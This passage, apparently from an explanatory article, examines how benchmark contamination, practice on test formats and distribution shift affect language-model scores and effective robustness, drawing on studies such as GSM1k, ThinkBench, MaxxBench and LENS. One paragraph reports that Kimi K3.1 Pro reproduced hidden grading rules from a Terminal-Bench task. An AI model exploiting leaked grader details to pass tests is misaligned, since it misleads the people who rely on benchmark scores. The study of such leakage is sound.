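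They then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 91.2% to 17.2% on GSM8K, and from first to last of the four models on the average of 20 benchmarks. It might have solved many of the reproduced questions anyway, so 17.2% is not an estimate of its arithmetic ability. ERNIE did not reproduce 19.9% of the GSM8K questions, and it got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of those it did reproduce. If the two groups are equally hard and the model had not memorised the first group in some less obvious way, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, much less than the 74-point drop.

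### Practice on the task

Developers can also raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. For example, some developers add instructions and answers to their pretraining text, or choose the text mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

Their analysis does use a fitted baseline, but it predicts accuracy from the amount of pretraining computation instead of from ID accuracy:

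A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is computation, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point where models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. This advantage almost disappeared once every model had received the same practice.

Contamination does not easily explain this result. The practice questions for MMLU came from other multiple-choice tests, and practising on them also removed the newer models' advantage on multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. Changing the format of MMLU also shrank the newer models' lead, from 6.8 points when they chose from listed options to 0.8 when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts without listing them. A memorised answer should help in both formats, whereas practice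 with listed options helps mainly in the first.

Training on questions like those in a test can also make one family of models look better than another. Without added training of this kind, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2 on MMLU, and Pythia did no better than guessing. After the same added training, all three families improved in much the same way as computation increased.

GSM1k cannot detect whether a model has practised word problems like those in GSM8K, because the problems in both tests have the same form. Such practice should improve accuracy on both tests, moving the model along the line that relates the two scores.

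### Altered competition problems

Researchers can alter old questions instead of writing new ones. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered 500 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 1983 to 2023, the 30 problems from 2024, and 198 science questions from GPQA. They used language models to put each question in a new setting, such as by turning an algebra problem into one about the growth rates of plants. They also made three versions with typing errors or irrelevant additions. The correct answer stayed the same.

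A model's score on the altered set is the average of its result on the new setting and its worst result on the other three versions. This lowers the score of any inconsistent model. A model that solves every version of every problem 80% of the time, at random, would solve all three error-filled versions only 51% of the time. Its altered score would be about 66%, even though the changes made nothing harder. Real models are more consistent than this, but part of the reported drop could still come from the scoring.

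Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, citing the Llama 3.1 models in particular. They report drops as a percentage of the original score and do not fit a baseline. The table shows how much the choice of measure affects the results on the 500 older AIME problems. The last two columns use a baseline with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.46, which passes almost exactly through the points for the two Llama models.

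| Model | Original | Altered | Relative drop | Drop in points | Baseline predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 8.7 | 34% | 4.5 | 8.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.4 | 31.8 | 25% | 10.6 | 31.7 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 19.7 | 29% | 8.1 | 19.6 | +0.1 |
| o1-preview | 74.2 | 65.9 | 11% | 8.3 | 64.5 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 82.8 | 10% | 9.2 | 87.9 | −5.1 |

The larger Llama model has a smaller relative drop than the smaller one but a larger drop in points, and on the logit scale the two are equally robust. DeepSeek-R1 has the smallest relative drop in the table but also the lowest ρ. Its low ρ could reflect a real weakness, or some of the altered problems could be faulty, which would limit the accuracy of the best models most. Human checkers approved all the altered versions of the 30 problems from 2024 but did not check those of the 500 older problems.

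The evidence for contamination is also mixed. Scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the older problems but 11.8% on those from 2024. The researchers attribute the difference to models having seen the older problems. This is plausible, but a single problem is worth 3.3 points on the 2024 exam, and when scores are very low, a few problems can produce a large relative drop. For example, Mixtral-8x7B's score on the older problems fell by 50% because it solved 3 instead of 6.

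Other studies of altered questions disagree about the effect of model size. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed the vocabulary of test questions without changing their meaning, which lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points. Larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop) but less on SQuAD (−0.47). The small models' lower scores may explain part of the MMLU result, since a model already close to guessing can't drop much further. In *SAGE* (2026), open models scored between 54% and 72% on HellaSwag but only 32% to 38% on altered versions. If ordinary models' accuracy on altered questions rises this little as their original accuracy rises, better models will have larger drops without having a lower ρ. About 13% of the altered questions that people checked broke the intended rules.

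### The latest models on changed software tasks

The most recent comparison of this kind uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

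These are raw drops, and two models are too few to show how much accuracy an ordinary model would lose. If DeepSeek lies on the baseline and the slope is 1, Kimi's predicted score on the changed tasks is 73.4%, which makes its ρ about −5 points. If the slope is 0.5, the predicted score is 68.2% and its ρ is about zero. With only 89 tasks, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The changed tasks may also be harder.

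Kimi's outputs are better evidence of contamination than its drop in score. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another benchmark for agents, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions for this task, it included four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks but the instructions do not mention. When solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

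When researchers fit lines to recent models, they usually compare different tasks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts GPQA scores from software-engineering scores for 34 models released up to March 2026. It leaves out one company's models at a time, so that no company influences its own baseline. A model above the line may simply be better at science than at programming, but the same method would also be a good way to fit a baseline for old and new versions of one test.

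### Changes in what users ask

Altered questions are synthetic shifts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* introduces LENS, a framework for studying natural shifts. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, then tested them on prompts from another. An "oracle" model, fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test, answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer.

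| What changed | Model loses to oracle | Model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The paper's main figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons the model lost. It is not a 73% drop in accuracy, because a slightly worse answer counts as a full loss. The two models were fairly evenly matched for changes over time.

The losses for user groups and places are surprisingly large. Better training data for some groups doesn't explain them, since every pair of groups was tested in both directions. But frequent users often sent near-copies of the same prompt. If these near-copies were split between the oracle's training data and the test, the oracle would have an unfair advantage, even though no exact prompt appeared in both.

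LENS has no fitted baseline, so it cannot be used to calculate ρ. Its results do suggest that increasing model size does not solve the problem, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse than its oracle about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Changes that an estimate leaves out

When researchers have no correct answers for new data, they often estimate a model's accuracy by reweighting its results on old data. Suppose a model gets 90% of short questions right and 60% of long ones. If the new data are half short and half long, the estimate is 75%. But if the new long questions require an unfamiliar method and the model gets only 40% of them right, its real accuracy is 65%. Reweighting by question type did not explain the SQuAD models' lower scores on Reddit and Amazon, perhaps for a similar reason.

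Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study how large this error can be. The omitted variable may be missing from the text, such as the writer's intention, or be in the text but missing from the numbers that represent it. Their worst-case estimate adds a penalty to the usual one:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + r · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

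Here σ measures how badly the observed features predict the model's errors, and ν grows as the reweighting becomes more uneven. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would add to predicting the errors, and C_D measures how much they would add to telling the old data from the new. The last factor, r, measures how closely those two contributions are related. (The paper writes r as ρ, but it is unrelated to effective robustness.) In the example, if σ = 0.4, ν = 1.2 and r · C_Y · C_D = 0.25, the penalty is 0.12. The error rate, estimated at 25%, could then be as high as 37%, and the true rate of 35% is within that limit.

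The study tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions. The first changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the second changed the reasoning required. The usual estimate was too optimistic for both, especially when the reasoning changed. The worst-case estimate can correct for this, but only with a good guess at the strength of the omitted variables. The study inferred that strength from the model's real results, which a developer without correct answers would not have.

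A fitted baseline avoids part of this problem because it uses other models' real scores on the new data. If an unobserved change makes the questions harder for every model, the baseline drops too. But it cannot correct for unobserved differences between the models, such as which ones were trained on the public test.

### Contamination, practice or robustness

A model below the line may have memorised the public test, practised its format, or have trouble with unfamiliar data. A model above the line may just have had less contamination or practice than the models that define the baseline. Similarly, prompted models may have a high ρ partly because they weren't trained on SQuAD. The table shows how a model's score should change relative to ordinary models under each explanation when researchers change one thing at a time.

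| Explanation | New questions, same source and format | Same questions, new format | New source, same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the public test | Falls | Mostly holds | Falls |
| Practised the format | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| Poor robustness to new sources | Holds | Holds | Falls |

GSM1k is a test of the first kind, and comparing MMLU with and without listed options is one of the second. ThinkBench changes the setting, adds errors and uses questions the models may have seen, so a drop could have several causes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that six models lost an average of 7.0 points on MMLU questions reworded to refer to things indirectly, and 19.8 points in law and ethics. These drops could also have more than one cause, because indirect wording can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

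The clearest experiment would follow the design of Miller and colleagues' SQuAD test sets. New questions from the original source would measure contamination, and new questions from other sources would measure any further drop in accuracy.

### Scores close to 100%

Even a well-designed test is a poor measure of ρ when models answer nearly every question correctly. Suppose the baseline has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1 on the logit scale. A model that scores 80% on the public test should then score 59.5% on the new one, so its ρ could be as high as +40.5 percentage points. For a model that scores 99%, the predicted score is 97.3%, which limits ρ to at most +2.7 points.

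Random error also matters more for scores near 100%, because the logit scale stretches small differences there. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 99% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The predicted score on the new test could be anywhere from 95.8% to 98.9%, a range wider than the largest possible positive ρ.

Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that scores 99.5% must be matching some of the wrong answers, which suggests memorisation rather than ability.

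When all the models have nearly the same public score, researchers also cannot estimate the slope of the baseline. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) hypothesises that models' scores converge sooner on public tests than on private ones. If so, public scores will usually stop distinguishing models while scores on the new test still can.

Other measures may still show differences between models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, asked nine models the same questions in 24 ways, for example with different wording or random characters added. On IMDb film reviews, all the models had between 95% and 97% accuracy, but the share of reviews on which a model gave the same answer every time ranged from 81% to 94%. Across six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency, but on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ,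 gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in accuracy and by 22 points in consistency (78% and 56%).

A model can give the same wrong answer 24 times, so consistency does not measure OOD accuracy. Measuring ρ for strong models requires harder questions, which must stay secret because later models can train on a public test. GSM1k's creators promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, partly because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy for new models by then.
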